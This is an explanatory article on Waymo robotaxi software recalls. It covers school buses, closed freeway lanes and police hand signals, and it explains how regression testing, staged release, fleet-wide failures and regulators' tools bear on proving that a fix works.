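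f(x, w + Δ) ≈ f(x, w) + g(x) · Δ

where g(x) lists how strongly the score in that scene depends on each weight. Take a network with only two weights and a retraining step of Δ = (0.1, −0.2). If g is (1, −1) for a school bus, its score rises by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, as the engineers intended. If g is (0.5, 0.4) for a half-hidden pedestrian, that score changes by 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03. A pedestrian who scored 0.51 now scores 0.48, and with a threshold of 0.50 the planner no longer receives the detection.

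Engineers look for such side effects with regression tests, which run the old and new versions through the same scenarios. They examine every scenario that the old version passed and the new one fails, even if the new version passes more in total. These tests can find a side effect only if the catalogue contains a scenario that reveals it.

Staged release limits the harm from side effects that the tests miss. The developer installs the new version on a few vehicles, watches the indicators, and then extends it to the rest of the fleet. But the first stage has to include enough of the relevant encounters to reveal rare faults. If a release mishandles one school bus in 500, and the first vehicles to receive it meet 300 buses, there is a 55 percent chance that they handle every one correctly and the fault goes unnoticed. By the time the fleet has met 3,000 buses, it will have mishandled about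 six on average.

### The school-bus fix

Waymo's school-bus recall began with a side effect of this kind. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. A test of the predictions alone could easily have missed this, because the danger came from how another part of the software used them.

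Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it while the bus's stop arm was still out. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and it installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. The process took 56 days from the first known event to the last updated car. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

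Evidence from outside the company was less reassuring. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, five of them after the company had assured the district that updates would fix the problem. In one case, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

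That alone does not show that the correction failed, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the correction and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 35 weeks of school, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two thirds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total count is not public, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers.

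Some later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. NTSB investigators found that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. That comparison is relevant to the overall risk, but it does not support the claim that the robotaxi stays stopped until the bus has finished loading.

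The recall also covered a narrower problem than the one NHTSA was investigating. Waymo's defect concerned cars that stopped or began to stop and then moved off too soon. In its information request, NHTSA asked about every time a car passed a bus that had its stop arm out or was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing. Waymo could therefore fix the cause it had found and still have cars passing school buses. An indicator that counts every illegal pass, whatever the cause, would show whether the hazard was gone.

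The correction probably removed one cause, but the January incident shows that the broader claim was still false. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

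### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had to address its cars' handling of freeway closures more than once. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

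The remedy changed both perception and planning. In its amended filing, Waymo says the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June. Because freeway driving had been suspended, the evidence for resuming it must have come mainly from sources such as simulation, test tracks and cars with safety drivers.

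The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the cars in the last three incidents entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

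The June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when they detected a possible construction zone. A rolling police roadblock may have no cones or signs, so the improvement might not have applied to this closely related situation, even if it worked in the ones engineers had studied.

From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November while still working on the remedy. It still had no final remedy at the end of the month.

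The June filing describes 13 entries, and the November recall describes 11, so the June update had not solved the problem. The counts alone do not show whether it helped, because that depends on how many closures the cars encountered in each period.

### An officer and a child

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car may have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. As in the van scene, the system has to allow for a person it cannot currently see. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before filing the recall.

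The January 2026 collision between a Waymo and a child near a school in Santa Monica resembles the van scene even more closely. NHTSA and the NTSB have both opened investigations. With the half-second delay and braking assumed for the robotaxi, a car needs about 7.9 metres to stop from the Waymo's speed of 17 mph, but only 3.7 metres from 10 mph. A lower speed can therefore prevent a collision that faster detection cannot, so critics focus on how the car approached the school.

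A single collision is weak evidence about a rate. At the target of one van collision per 100 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have had almost three in its 271 million driverless miles. But the collision is a good reason to check the claim that the vehicle slows down where children may be hidden. Engineers can do this without waiting for another injury by measuring how fast the fleet passes double-parked cars outside schools at drop-off time.

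### One weakness across the whole fleet

The 13 freeway entries in Waymo's June filing happened on only three days, with seven on one day. That clustering would be very unlikely if each car had made an independent mistake. The same software probably encountered the same arrangement of cones and made the same error each time. The company can prevent repeats by keeping other cars away from the site after the first mistake, but only if somebody notices it quickly enough.

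San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 caused a larger failure of this kind. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. It said a surge of these requests had delayed the answers.

In a simple model, such a system can break down quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars normally ask for help once every two hours and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. The fleet then sends about eight requests a minute, enough to keep four assistants busy. Now suppose that during a power cut each car reaches a dark signal and asks for help after every two minutes of driving. Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, but 280 moving cars are enough to generate that many. The other 720 cars are stopped at any given moment, and each waits about five minutes for an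 answer.

Each answer takes 30 seconds, so preventing any car from waiting longer than that would require at least 200 assistants, nearly all of them idle on a normal day. A cheaper remedy, which Waymo said it would adopt, is to send the cars information about the power cut so that they can cross without remote help. The developer then needs evidence that the cars handle dark signals safely on their own.

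Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, because each car's request is reasonable on its own. Developers need to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff together and monitor how many cars are stopped at once. The shutdown of Baidu's Apollo Go cars in Wuhan in April 2026 suggests that other operators are exposed to fleet-wide failures too.

### What regulators can do

NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not capture incidents in which a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. NHTSA can investigate such incidents and demand information. In the school-bus case, Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had requested, and whether it would file a recall. The 12 January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo was still operating in Austin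 at those times.

A recall begins when a manufacturer reports a safety defect. In its letter on Waymo's 2025 recall over gates and chains, NHTSA says the company may not sell an affected vehicle or put it into interstate commerce until the vehicle is repaired, and must file eight quarterly progress reports. When the fault is in software and the company owns every car, it has no outside owners to notify and no garage visits to arrange. Waymo often finishes the repair before the recall, so the recall mainly creates a public record that NHTSA can later check.

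| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Finished 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | Finished 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into flooded lanes | Interim limits by 20 April 2026 |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Finished 29 June 2026 |
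| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No final remedy by the end of November |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for an officer | Finished 6 November 2026 |

Press reports disagree about the size of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but Waymo's filing gives that number for the June recall, which covered only the fifth-generation system. Rivers gives 4,488 for November, including sixth-generation vehicles. The school-bus query's count of 2,895 vehicles is separate from the 3,067 in the recall it examines.

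State permits allow a faster response. California's restriction took effect two days after the three cars entered the closure on Highway 101, while NHTSA opened its school-bus query almost a year after the correction. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo therefore cannot use driverless cars on California's freeways to gather evidence that a new fix works there.

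A company can also narrow the ODD while it works on a remedy. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for the flooding recall. After the construction-zone entries in May, Waymo restricted freeway driving. Narrowing the ODD is quick and avoids the side effects of retraining, but some limits are easier to enforce than others. A car can avoid freeways by following its map, but to keep it out of floods, the company must know where water is collecting.

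### Two readings of frequent recalls

Waymo called the November recalls standard steps in its approach to safety, and there is a good argument for this view. Its own monitoring caught the first known school-bus event, it reported defects that had injured nobody, and it could update every car within weeks. A company with no recalls might have safer vehicles, or it might be finding or reporting fewer problems. If regulators and the public treated every recall as a failure, companies would have a reason not to report defects.

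The opposing view is that Waymo approved claims too early and discovered the mistakes on public roads. The number of recalls isn't enough to judge this, but the history of each problem helps. No catalogue covers every situation, so a growing fleet will keep finding new ones, and a recall over a hand signal from a hidden officer could happen even after careful work before launch. The school-bus fault is more troubling because a software update introduced it and it got through both testing and the first weeks of the release. The closed-lane case is the strongest evidence of early approval. Waymo twice restricted freeway driving and later judged the cars ready to return, and both times they entered closed lanes again. The DMV justified its ban by citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions.

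Waymo therefore needs stronger evidence for its next return to the freeway than it had for the last one. Suppose its cars have been entering one in every 1,000 closed lanes they come across. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fix has reduced the rate to less than one in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 closures without an entry. Some of these could come from cars with safety drivers and the rest from simulation, provided the closures vary and include layouts the engineers did not use to develop the fix.
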